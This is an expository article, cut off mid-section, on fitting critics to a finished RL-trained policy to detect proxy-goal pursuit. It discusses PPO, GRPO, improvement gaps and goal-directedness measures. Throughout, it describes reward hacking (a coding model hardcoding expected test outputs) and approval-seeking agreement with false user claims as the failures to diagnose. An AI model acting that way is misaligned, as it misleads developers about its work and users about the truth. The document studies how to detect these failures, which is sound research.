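# Whether a critic fitted after training can reveal that a policy pursues a proxy goal

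## What a critic is and how one is fitted to a finished policy

Reinforcement learning gives each of a system's actions or finished attempts a numerical score, called a reward, and adjusts the system so that high-scoring behavior becomes more likely. Programs that play video games learn this way, and developers of large language models commonly add a stage of reinforcement learning after a model has learned to predict text. Developers base the score on something they can measure, such as whether code passes its tests or a final answer matches the key, but this is rarely what they want for its own sake.

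A model that writes code might be rewarded when its program passes a handful of visible tests. Its developers want correct programs, but the model may have learned either to write them or to make the tests pass by any means, including copying the expected outputs into the code. On many tasks the results look alike. An investigator could conceivably tell the difference using critics, which are models that predict how much reward a system will collect from a given point onward. The investigator would fit one critic to the finished system's test scores and another to a careful measurement of its programs' correctness, then compare the two. Whether this comparison could reveal what the system pursues depends a good deal on what a critic is and what goes into fitting one.

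### Policies, returns and values

A *policy*, written π, is the trained system seen as a rule that gives a probability to each action in each situation, or *state*. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to apply this to a language model. The prompt is the first state, and each generated token (a word or piece of a word) is an action. Each later state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt together with the text written so far.

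The *return* is the total reward collected from a point onward. Chance enters into what a policy does next, so the return from a given state varies from one attempt to another, and the *value* of the state is its average:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\, r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \mid s_t = s \,\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step t, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. With language models, developers commonly set γ to 1 and give the task reward only when the answer is complete. The value of a prefix is then the average final score the policy would get if it completed that prefix many times. If the score is pass-or-fail, the value is the probability of a pass.

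Suppose the coding model has written half a function, and 70 of every 100 continuations from there pass the tests. The value of that prefix is 0.7. The *action value* of a possible next token, written Q, is the expected return if the policy chooses that token now and continues as usual afterwards. If the token leads to a prefix from which 90 of every 100 continuations pass, its action value is 0.9. The token's *advantage* is its action value minus the value of the current prefix, which is 0.2 here.

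A value is specific to one policy and one reward. The same half-written function would have a higher value if a stronger programmer were finishing it, or if the same programmer faced more lenient tests.

### Training with a critic and training without one

Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a language model because there are too many possible continuations. A *critic*, or value model, is a neural network that estimates them. Actor-critic methods train the policy (the actor) and the critic together, and the best-known such method for language models is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). In each round of PPO, the policy writes answers and a reward model scores them. The critic estimates the average return at every prefix, and the algorithm compares the return after each token with the critic's prediction. Tokens that led to a higher return than predicted become more probable and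 the others less probable, while a clipping rule discourages large changes. The critic then trains on the new returns before the next round.

The critic reduces noise in the policy's updates. A raw score of 1 shows that an answer passed, but on an easy prompt nearly every answer passes, so a pass carries little information about which tokens to encourage. Subtracting the expected score as a *baseline* removes much of this noise without changing the average direction of the update. PPO can also use the critic's estimate in place of reward that has yet to arrive. This reduces noise further but introduces bias, because any error in the critic then affects the policy.

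For language models, that trade-off may not be worthwhile. Ahmadian and colleagues varied the setting that controls how heavily PPO relies on its critic, using Llama-7B models and a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. PPO reached lower rewards the more it relied on the critic. REINFORCE, a much older and simpler method that raises the probability of outputs that scored well, beat PPO in every pairing of model and dataset they tried, by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate. Their explanation is that a pre-trained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step, so there is little of the noise that critics were meant to reduce. PPO also requires up to four models in memory at once: the policy, a reference copy of it, the reward model and the critic.

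Critic-free training keeps the baseline and drops the network. In REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO, the policy writes k answers to the same prompt, and each answer's baseline is the average score of the other k − 1:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

If two of four answers pass, a passing answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 and a failing one has 0 − 2/3 = −2/3. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), an overview of the mathematics, gives the same reason for using RLOO, which is that it reduces variance without keeping a critic in memory.

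*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the whole group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In the example of four answers, this gives +1 and −1. For a group of k answers, RLOO's advantage is the difference from the group average multiplied by k/(k − 1), so apart from that constant factor, the two methods differ only in GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In its basic form, GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, whether the token is part of the decisive step or is only punctuation.

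GRPO owes much of its popularity to the memory and compute it saves by training without a critic. The critic is typically as large as the policy, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) puts the saving at roughly half of training memory and compute. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. GRPO is now common wherever a program can check the answers, as in mathematics and coding, according to *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026).

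A model trained with GRPO or RLOO comes with no critic to examine. The group average that these methods use instead estimates only the value of the prompt, not of a half-written answer, and it is used for a single update. PPO does leave a critic, but its usefulness is doubtful. It was trained while the policy kept changing, and its target normally included a penalty for drifting away from the reference model, so its predictions mix the reward with that penalty. In either case, an investigator who wants to estimate the finished policy's expected reward alone has reason to fit a new critic.

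### Fitting a critic afterwards

A *post-hoc critic* is a critic fitted to the behavior of a policy after its training has ended and its weights are frozen. The investigator has the policy write several complete answers to each of a large set of prompts, then scores every answer using a chosen signal. Each answer is cut into its prefixes, and every prefix is labeled with the answer's final score, so a 5,000-token answer that passed yields 5,000 training examples, all marked "pass". The investigator then trains a network to predict the label from the prefix. This network is usually a language model with a small scoring layer in place of the layer that predicts the next token.

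The labels are often misleading one by one. An answer may contain a bad blunder and pass anyway, and the prefix that ends in the blunder still gets the label "pass". The method works because other answers go through similar prefixes and fail. Let q be the true probability of a pass from some prefix, and let p be the critic's prediction there. The expected cross-entropy loss, the standard penalty for a wrong probability, is

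$$-q \ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

If the policy succeeds from a given prefix with probability q and the critic predicts p, the slope of the expected cross-entropy loss with respect to p is −q/p + (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero exactly when p = q. Expected squared error has its minimum at the same point. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the critic therefore learns how often the policy succeeds from that prefix, which is the prefix's value. However, 5,000 prefixes of one answer share a single outcome, so they carry much less information than 5,000 separate continuations would.

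Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) carried out this procedure on a large scale in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model distilled from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They began with 94,000 mathematics problems and kept about 50,000 whose answers a program could verify. For each problem they collected 14 attempts from four models of different sizes, chose four random points in each attempt, and had the policy finish the solution from each point, which made 56 completions per problem. After they dropped the problems on which all 56 failed, 2.5 million completions remained.

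Each completion was labeled correct, incorrect, or, if it ran past the length limit, incomplete. The critic, which also has 1.5 billion parameters, learned to predict the completion's label at every token. Its value estimate is the probability it gives to "correct". Training took 24 hours on 128 H100 processors.

The design separates the model that begins an answer from the model that completes it, which is useful well beyond mathematics. Openings can come from any source, but what the critic estimates depends on which model completes them, and here that was always the same frozen model. Wang and colleagues state that the ideal classifier's probability for "correct" equals the expected reward of completions that this model writes from the given prefix. An investigator can therefore estimate the reward a policy would get from situations it seldom reaches by itself, as long as that policy writes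 the completions.

Their filter would suit an investigator less well. Problems on which every completion fails are of little use to a search method, but an investigator should keep those on which the policy always passes the visible tests and always fails the complete ones.

To find better answers, the model searches by writing its reasoning in blocks of 4,096 tokens, with two candidate blocks at a time for each line of reasoning, and the critic selects the more promising ones. A vote among the finished answers, weighted by the critic, then determines the final answer. Over four high-school competitions, with a budget of 256 generations, accuracy averaged 45.7%, against 39.7% for a simple majority vote. Weighting the vote without any search gave 43.2%, so more than half of the gain came from judging complete answers and the rest from guiding the search. A version that chose blocks at random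 did worse, so the guidance contributed something.

The gain was smaller when the same critic guided a larger related model. With 14 billion parameters, that model scored 61.0% with the critic and 59.6% with majority voting. Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's reasoning differed from the text the critic trained on, and they recommend training new critics for new policies.

They also used the old critic to guide a copy of the small model that they had trained further with PPO, and it still helped. This is encouraging for search, but an investigator should be cautious about using an old critic for diagnosis. The critic was still predicting how the original model would finish. Such predictions can help search as long as they rank the candidates in roughly the right order, but diagnosis may need values that are accurate for the policy being studied.

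A closer precedent is *KARL* (2026), a Databricks AI Research report on agents that answer questions by repeatedly querying a document collection. The team trained the agents from GLM 4.5 Air, an open model, using reinforcement learning without a learned critic. The algorithm instead estimated the value of each prompt from a group of attempts at it. After this training, the team fitted a critic to one of the agents. They had the agent produce complete search sessions, labeled each as right or wrong, and trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model, to predict the outcome at every token.

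In an agent's session, unlike in a mathematics problem, much of the text comes from retrieved documents that the policy did not write. The team kept those tokens in the critic's context but left them out of the loss, so the critic was trained to make predictions only at the tokens the agent wrote.

At each step of the guided search, the agent proposed two continuations and the critic chose one. Several such searches ran in parallel, followed by a vote weighted by the critic. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which the agent must identify a single entity that fits several scattered clues, the score rose from 59.6 for a single attempt to 70.4 with 17 parallel searches. Part of that rise came from making many attempts and voting, but the critic also contributed, since weighted votes scaled better than unweighted ones. This result is for KARL-BCP, an agent trained only on that task, not for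 the multi-task agent the report is named after.

Both teams built their critics for search. Each fitted its critic only to the correctness of the final answer, and neither asked whether the policy was pursuing something else. Their results show that it is practical to fit a useful critic to a finished language model, even one trained without a critic, and in *KARL* a fairly small network was enough.

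### Where the second signal comes from

A diagnosis like the one sketched at the start needs two critics of the same policy. The *proxy critic* predicts the *proxy reward*, a measurable signal that agrees with the intended goal in some situations but not in others. The *intended critic* predicts an *intended-goal signal*, a separate measurement of what the designers wanted, such as a complete test suite or a careful human verdict. The investigator can use one set of sampled answers for both critics by scoring each answer with both signals. Which of the two signals the investigator already has is a harder question, and the answer depends on what went wrong.

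In *reward hacking*, a policy earns high proxy reward while failing the intended task. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses r* for the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ for the reward used in training. The reward is misspecified whenever r̃ ranks outputs differently from r*. Hacking occurs when optimization shifts the policy towards outputs that do well on r̃ but worse on r*. The coding model that copies expected outputs into its program is an example.

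Here the developers still have the proxy, which is the tests or the reward model they trained with, and they can run it on as many new answers as they like. They lack a cheap and reliable measure of correctness, since they would presumably have trained on one if it had been available. The intended critic will therefore tend to rest on fewer and more expensive labels, which have errors of their own. A hidden test suite can have gaps, and human reviewers can overlook a flaw or disagree about it.

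*Goal misgeneralization* is a different failure, in which the policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only during training. It can happen even when the reward is correct. The standard example is an agent in the video game CoinRun that was correctly rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the far end of the level during training, and when it was placed elsewhere, the agent still ran to the end. The training records don't list "reach the end of the level" as an objective because nobody set it as one.

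When the recorded reward is the intended-goal signal, the investigator has to guess the proxy and turn that guess into a scoring rule before fitting a critic to it. In a simple game, anyone who watches the agent play may quickly guess right. A language model has far more candidate proxies. It might favor answers that sound confident, resemble the examples in its training data, or agree with the user. If a comparison finds nothing under one guess, that is evidence against that guess but not against the others.

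The survey lists goal misgeneralization among the "synonymous or closely related concepts" that writers use for reward hacking. That grouping is reasonable for a literature survey, because in both failures a policy does well by one standard and badly by another. But the two require different work when fitting critics. An investigator who suspects reward hacking has to work on measuring the goal, while one who suspects misgeneralization spends most of the effort working out what the proxy could be. It may not be clear which situation applies to an unfamiliar model, and a model whose reward was slightly wrong may also have misgeneralized.

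### What the regression estimates

Suppose both signals are available and both critics fit well. Each then estimates a quantity of the same form, where s is a prefix, y a completion and R whichever signal provided the labels:

$$V^{\pi}_{R}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\left[R(s, y)\right]$$

The policy generates the completions in this expression, but the investigator supplies the reward R. No step in the procedure tests whether R has anything to do with why the policy wrote those completions.

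Suppose the reward R is the number of commas in the finished answer. The investigator can count the commas in every sample, label every prefix with its sample's total, and train a network on the labels. The network may learn to predict the total very well, because writing habits are regular, but nobody would conclude that the model writes in order to produce commas. The procedure is the same when R is the visible-test score, so an accurate critic for that score is no better evidence that the model aims to pass the tests.

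Correlated rewards also make it harder to tell which goal a policy pursues. In *KARL*, guidance from the critic also raised the share of relevant documents the agent found, although the critic was trained only on whether the answer was right. Finding relevant documents helps the agent answer correctly, so a prediction of one works fairly well as a prediction of the other. Passing visible tests and writing correct code are similarly related on most ordinary programming tasks. A model that aims to write correct code will pass the visible tests nearly all the time, so its proxy critic will predict high scores.

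A low forecast from the intended critic is not decisive either, because a model that tries to write correct code but lacks the skill will also fail the complete tests. Regression on observed rewards trains a critic to predict whichever reward the investigator supplied, whatever goal the policy pursues.

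## What comparing two critics of one policy can show in theory

With a proxy critic and an intended critic fitted to the same policy, an investigator has two predictions for every prefix and can subtract one from the other. Let R̃ be the proxy reward and R* the intended-goal signal. Both values at a prefix s are averages over the same completions, so the difference between the averages is the average of the differences:

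$$V^{\pi}_{\tilde R}(s)-V^{\pi}_{R^*}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\left[\tilde R(s,y)-R^*(s,y)\right]=V^{\pi}_{\tilde R-R^*}(s)$$

Values are linear in the reward, so the investigator could get the same difference between the two critics' values by scoring every answer by R̃ − R* and fitting a single critic to those scores. This also holds when the policy receives reward at many steps, as long as both critics use the same discount.

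In the coding example, suppose both signals are pass-or-fail and the complete test suite includes the visible tests. R̃ − R* is then 1 for a program that passes the visible tests but fails the complete suite, and 0 for every other program. The difference between the critics is the probability that the finished program will pass the visible tests but fail the complete suite. A classifier trained directly on these 0-or-1 values may well estimate that probability better, because the two critics make separate errors, which can add up when one output is subtracted from the other.

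### What subtraction adds to the scores

Averaged over the starting prompts, the difference between the critics equals the difference between the policy's mean scores. If the policy passes the visible tests on 90% of attempts and the complete suite on 60%, the average difference is 0.30. Anyone can calculate this from the scored answers without fitting a critic. The difference could come from copied outputs or from genuine attempts that mishandle unusual inputs.

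Critics can also show where in an answer the difference becomes predictable. Suppose that on one problem, one critic predicts 0.90 at the prompt and the other predicts 0.60. The model then writes a line that checks whether the input equals the example in a visible test, and the predictions move to 0.98 and 0.05. The difference grows from 0.30 to 0.93 at that line, so the investigator knows where to read closely.

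The difference can jump like this only if the outcome was still uncertain beforehand. Without discounting, the value of a prefix is the average of the values of the prefixes that can follow it, weighted by the policy's probabilities. The difference can therefore rise at one token only if other possible tokens would have lowered it. If the policy copies the expected outputs on this problem every time, the difference is near 1 at the prompt and at every later prefix, so we can use it to identify the problem but not the line where the copying happens.

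Critics also produce forecasts for outputs that nobody has scored. These are mostly useful for the intended-goal signal, which may depend on slow human review. An intended critic trained on a few thousand verdicts can rank a much larger set of answers for further checking, although it may miss kinds of exploits that those verdicts didn't include.

Subtraction also requires a common scale. If the proxy is a reward model's score between −5 and 5 and the intended-goal signal is a verdict of 0 or 1, the size of the difference depends largely on the reward model's arbitrary units. An investigator can standardize both signals first, but this sets both means to zero, which removes the average difference and leaves only the relative differences between prefixes.

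### Accurate predictions and high values

As with the comma count, a critic can accurately predict a reward that the policy does not pursue, even if the policy acts at random. For example, suppose a walker in a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5 from left to right, steps left or right with equal probability until it reaches either end. From cell k, it reaches cell 5 first with probability k/5. With enough of these walks to fit to, a critic for reaching cell 5 first will correctly predict 0.4 from cell 2, and a critic for reaching cell 0 first will correctly predict 0.6, although the walker pursues neither end.

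The remaining errors in this example come from the walker's coin flips. For any reward, a policy that always acts the same way in the same situation can have a critic with no error. Low error therefore shows that the behavior is regular and the critic is well fitted.

High predicted values can also mislead. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023, *CoinRun*) trained an agent on levels of the game CoinRun with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. Without discounting, an accurate intended critic for this agent would predict about 0.59 on average, which might suggest that the agent was moderately skilled at collecting coins. But a baseline that only cycled through three rightward moves got the coin in 55.50% of levels. The trained agent's small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and lava.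 In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

### The improvement gap

Values describe what happens when the policy carries on as usual. To learn whether it is choosing well by some standard, an investigator also needs to know what its other options were worth. The *improvement gap* is the highest action value available in a state minus the value of following the policy there:

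$$G^{\pi}_{R}(s)=\max_a Q^{\pi}_{R}(s,a)-V^{\pi}_{R}(s)$$

The improvement gap is never negative, because the value is an average of the action values and an average cannot exceed the largest of them. For the random walker in cell 2, the value for reaching cell 5 first is 0.4. Stepping right leads to cell 3, where the chance is 0.6, so the gap is 0.2. The gap for reaching cell 0 first is also 0.2. The critics for both ends are perfectly accurate, and the gaps correctly show that the walker could do more to reach either one.

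If the gap is zero in every state, the policy is optimal for that reward. In any plan that departs from the policy several times and then returns to it, the last departure gains nothing, because the policy acts as usual afterward and the gap is zero in the state where the departure happens. That departure can be dropped, which makes the one before it the last, and the same reasoning removes each remaining departure in turn. The argument needs a zero gap in every state that a departure could reach, including states the policy never visits by itself.

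This condition is the starting point of inverse reinforcement learning, which begins with observed behavior and looks for rewards that would make it optimal. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for a policy that takes action a₁ in every state:

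$$\left(P_{a_1}(i)-P_a(i)\right)\left(I-\gamma P_{a_1}\right)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every state } i \text{ and every other action } a$$

Here $R$ lists the reward in each state, and $P_a(i)$ lists the probabilities of the next states after action $a$ in state $i$. The product $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ lists the state values under the policy. The whole expression is the average value of the next state after the policy's action, minus the average value after the alternative. When it is never negative, no single change of action improves on the policy, and the improvement gap is zero everywhere.

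Komanduru and Honorio note that a reward of zero in every state always meets this condition. Many other rewards usually meet it too, so the condition can rule out a candidate goal but can't identify which goal the policy pursues. Few trained policies are exactly optimal for either the proxy or the intended reward, so in practice an investigator would compare the sizes of the gaps under the two rewards. Multiplying a reward by ten also multiplies its gap by ten, so the investigator should first divide each gap by the range of returns possible under that reward.

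### Measuring the gap in a language model

Language models simplify one part of the calculation. When a policy appends a token to a prefix, the next state is certain: it is the longer prefix. With reward only at the end and no discounting,

$$Q^{\pi}_{R}(s,a)=V^{\pi}_{R}(s\cdot a)$$

where s·a is the prefix with token a added. A critic that predicts values can therefore supply action values too, if the investigator appends each candidate token and runs the critic again. The equation needs a change for an agent that uses tools. After a search query, the retrieved documents become part of the next state, and the action value is an average over what the search might return.

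Tokens the policy seldom chooses are harder to evaluate, and they are often the interesting ones, because a policy that nearly always copies expected outputs will rarely begin a general solution. A critic trained on the policy's own answers has seen few prefixes containing these tokens, so its predictions there may be little more than guesses. The investigator has to append the token, let the frozen policy finish the answer many times, and score the results. Wang and colleagues used much the same method when they had their small model complete openings written by other models.

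Small differences between action values take many completions to detect. If two tokens have action values near 0.5, then 50 completions of each give a standard error of 0.1 for the difference, which is enough to notice a true difference of 0.2. Detecting a difference of 0.02 equally well takes 5,000 completions of each. Komanduru and Honorio found that the number of samples needed to recover a valid reward likewise grows with the inverse square of the margin by which the policy's actions beat the alternatives.

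Taking the maximum introduces its own bias. Suppose 20 candidate tokens all have a true action value of 0.5, and the investigator estimates each from 50 completions. The highest estimate will be about 0.63 on average by chance, so a policy with no room for improvement will seem to have a gap of 0.13. The investigator can avoid this bias by picking the best token using one set of completions and estimating its value using another.

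### Policies trained with a penalty for drifting

The ordinary improvement gap is the wrong standard for many language models, because their training rewarded a high task score but also penalized drift from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a weight λ times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own outputs. A policy that is optimal for this combined objective keeps some probability on low-scoring tokens, because removing it entirely would increase the penalty more than the task score.

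The exact form comes from a short derivation. At a given prefix, the best policy chooses its token probabilities to maximize

$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[Q(s,a)-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right]$$

At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one token to another must gain nothing, and this requires the quantity in brackets to be the same for every token. That common quantity is the *soft value* of the prefix, V_soft(s). Rearranging gives

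$$\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}=\frac{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)-V_{\text{soft}}(s)}{\lambda},\qquad V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\lambda\log\sum_a\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a)/\lambda}$$

The numerator on the right side of the left-hand equation is the *soft advantage*. The soft value of a complete answer is its reward. Each token's soft action value is the soft value of the prefix formed by adding that token, so the calculation runs backwards from the end of the answer to the prompt.

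Suppose a user states a falsehood and asks whether it is true. The reference model begins with "Yes" 10% of the time and "No" 90% of the time. The proxy reward is the user's approval, which is 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". The intended-goal signal is accuracy, which is 0 for "Yes" and 1 for "No". With λ = 0.5, the policy optimal for approval says "Yes" with probability 0.1e²/(0.1e² + 0.9), or about 45%, while the policy optimal for accuracy says it about 1.5% of the time. If the trained model says "Yes" 45% of the time, its log-ratio to the reference model for that token is log 4.5, or about 1.5. The soft advantage divided by λ is also about 1.5 under approval, but about −1.9 under accuracy.

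The ordinary gap is misleading here. The trained model earns 0.45 in approval on average and could earn 1 by always saying "Yes", so its gap under the proxy is 0.55, even though it is exactly optimal for approval when the penalty is included.

An investigator can compute the soft values for a candidate reward from the reference model alone, because working backwards through the equations gives

$$V_{\text{soft}}(s)=\lambda\log\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid s)}\left[e^{R(s,y)/\lambda}\right]$$

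But when λ is small, a few rare high-scoring answers dominate this average, and sampling may miss them. Fitting critics to the finished policy, with the penalty subtracted from each return, avoids the exponential. Those critics match the soft values only if the policy is optimal for the candidate reward, so a mismatch is evidence against the candidate.

The test also assumes that training came close to its optimum, which early stopping or clipped updates can prevent. If training used no penalty, the investigator has to estimate λ from the behavior, and a bad estimate could make either reward look wrong. The log-ratio measures only how training changed the policy from the reference model. If the reference model already agreed with users 45% of the time and training didn't change that, the log-ratio is zero and the test misses the habit.

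### A corridor with a coin

An example shows how the improvement gap can miss a clear failure. In the earlier corridor of cells 0 to 5, the agent starts in cell 2 and always moves right, although the environment allows it to turn back at a wall. The first time an agent reaches the rewarded cell, it receives a reward of 0.9^(n−1), where n is the step on which it arrives. Later visits earn nothing. The intended goal is to reach the coin, and the proxy is to reach the right-hand end.

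When the coin is in cell 5, the agent reaches it on its third step, for a discounted return of 0.9², or 0.81, under both rewards. Both critics output 0.81 at the start and agree in every other cell, so comparing them cannot distinguish the two goals.

Now the coin moves to cell 0. The proxy critic still outputs 0.81, and the intended critic, fitted to the policy's behavior in this new corridor, outputs 0. The failure is visible in the scores. The intended improvement gap in cell 2 is also 0, so it doesn't reveal that the agent is passing up a better move. To find the value of a step left, the investigator lets the agent take that step and then follow the policy. The agent goes to cell 1, turns round and walks right, never reaching the coin, so the step left is worth 0, the same as a step right.

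| Cell | Intended value of the policy | Value of one step left, then the policy | Improvement gap | Best return available | Best return after moving right | Loss from moving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.810 | 0.190 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.729 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.810 | 0.656 | 0.154 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |

The gap appears only in cell 1, where one step left reaches the coin, and the agent never goes there. The intended critic also has no prediction error in any cell the agent visits, so measuring its error there doesn't reveal the proxy goal either.

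*Optimal values*, the returns of the best possible behavior from each point onward, reveal the fault. From cell 2, an agent that takes two steps left earns 0.9. An agent that moves right first and then behaves perfectly needs four steps in total and earns 0.9³, or 0.729, so moving right lowers the return by 0.171. A post-hoc critic cannot provide these numbers because it predicts the return of this policy, which turns away from the coin whenever it can.

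Starting the agent in cell 1 or replacing two moves in a row instead of one would also expose the problem. Similarly, if a language model tends to copy expected outputs, changing one token will seldom produce a correct program, because the model may return to copying a few tokens later. The investigator can instead have another model write the first half of a general solution and let the policy finish it. A single correct program from any source also shows that an intended return of 1 was achievable from the prompt, even when nobody can compute the optimal value.

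### Candidate goals and the actions they predict

Some methods for goal recognition, the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its actions, rely on near-optimal action values. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) trained a separate Q-function for each candidate goal, with a reward of 100 for reaching that goal and 0 otherwise. They then chose the goal whose Q-function best fitted an observed agent's actions. Each Q-function estimates the return an agent pursuing that goal could get, which a post-hoc critic does not.

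The paper tests three measures of how well each goal's Q-function fits the observed behavior. The first sums the Q-values of the observed actions. The second converts each Q-function into action probabilities and computes a KL divergence from the observed behavior. The third records how soon the observed agent takes an action that an agent pursuing the goal would choose with probability 0.1 or less.

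In the corridor with the coin in cell 0, the three observed moves are all to the right. With exact optimal values and a reward of 1 for arrival, their action values total 0.81 + 0.9 + 1 = 2.71 for the right-hand end and 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 1.98 for the coin. The measure correctly favors the right-hand end, whereas the improvement gap detected nothing in the cells visited.

Amado and colleagues tested the method on block stacking, the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and grid navigation. They gave each of the 30 basic problems four candidate goals that were deliberately close together, then made seven versions of each problem by hiding observations or adding mistaken moves. When every action was visible and there were no mistakes, the KL measure always identified the goal. When only 10% of the steps were visible, it identified the goal in 80% of block and grid problems and 90% of Hanoi problems.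 Mistaken moves reduced its accuracy more. On block problems with mistakes and half the steps hidden, its answers included the true goal only half the time.

These results support comparing candidates by the actions they predict, but they do not test two critics fitted to one finished policy. The true goal was always one of the four candidates, and a planning program had generated the observed paths to reach it efficiently. An agent with a fifth goal would still have received one of the four labels. *ODGR* (2024), a follow-up on goals that can change during observation, still assumes that the agent pursues only one goal at a time, whereas a language model might give some weight to both approval and accuracy. Computation is also a limitation, because the team stored its Q-functions as tables for small puzzles, and the equivalent for a language model would probably mean training another model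 for every candidate goal.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how well a goal explains behavior. The method takes a candidate utility function and builds a family of model agents that pursue it with varying reliability. Each agent chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(β · Q_soft), where β = 0 gives random behavior and a large β gives nearly perfect pursuit. This is the penalized policy of the approval example with β = 1/λ and a reference model that gives every action the same probability. The method finds the β that best predicts the real policy, and MEG is how much better that prediction is than chance, measured in log-probability.

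The first example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best-fitting model agent does the same and predicts each choice with an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the MEG score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. Doubling the utility doesn't change the score, because the best-fitting β halves, so MEG avoids the units problem that affects raw differences between critics.

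For the three moves in the corridor, the score for reaching the right-hand end is 3 log 2, or 2.08, which is the maximum. The score for the coin in cell 0 is 0.29, but it comes from a model agent with a negative β, which avoids the coin. Of the eight possible sequences of three moves, six never reach cell 0. An agent that chose at random among those six would take the observed path with probability 1/6 instead of 1/8, so the score is log(8/6), or 0.29. MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure is positive when a policy avoids a goal as well as when it pursues one, and they suggest attaching a minus sign when the policy does worse than chance. An investigator comparing a proxy with an intended goal should do so.

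The experiments used a small grid with a cliff. The score fell as the policy became more random. It also fell for optimal policies when the target region grew from one square to four, because many policies reach an easy target, which makes reaching it weaker evidence that a policy pursues it. Similarly, in the coding example, if nearly any sensible program passes the visible tests, a high pass rate is poor evidence that the model aims to pass them.

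Computing MEG requires running various policies in the environment, and MacDermott and colleagues expect it to become intractable in large environments. The result also depends on which outcomes are measured. A deterministic policy looks maximally directed towards its own actions if the class of utilities is broad enough, so they warn that scoring a language model against its own output text would reveal little. The proxy and intended signals should therefore measure something beyond the wording, such as whether a program it writes works.

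### Unable or not trying

If the corridor agent could not move left at all, it would still start in cell 2, walk right, and earn 0.81 from the proxy and 0 from the coin in cell 0. Both post-hoc critics would be unchanged. The optimal return from cell 2 is still 0.9 for an agent that can use both moves, so the loss from moving right is still 0.171. The goal-recognition sums and the MEG scores would not change either, because the observed actions are the same. The investigator would notice the difference only by trying to force a step left, in any cell, and finding that the agent cannot take it.

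If the investigator instead counts only the moves this agent can make, going right is its only option. Its best available return from the coin is then 0, so it loses nothing by going right. MEG is also 0 for every goal, because the agent has no choice for a goal to explain. Whether the agent is failing to pursue the coin depends on which moves it can make, which neither critic measures.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make a related point with a stone that supposedly craves cheese. The stone cannot move, so nothing it could do would serve that goal better. MEG gives the stone a score of 0, but this is also the highest score possible in that situation, so they think it does not show that the goal is absent. They argue that a measure must separate being optimized towards a goal from being able to reach it, and they also conclude that goal-directedness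 has no objective measure. Comparing two stated rewards requires less than such a measure, since the investigator only needs to know which reward better predicts the policy's choices, but it still assumes that the policy had more than one option.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) addresses part of the problem by comparing two explanations of a path, one in which an agent pursues some reward from a list and one in which a device follows a fixed rule. In a small grid, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location was classed as an agent with probability 0.9999, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The comparison separates aimless failure from capable pursuit of something else. It would probably not separate the two corridor agents, because an agent that can only move right reaches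 the right-hand end as reliably as one that prefers to move right.

A separate test of capability is the more direct answer. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the share of its achievable improvement over chance that a model actually realizes:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{random}}}{J_{\text{ceiling}}-J_{\text{random}}}$$

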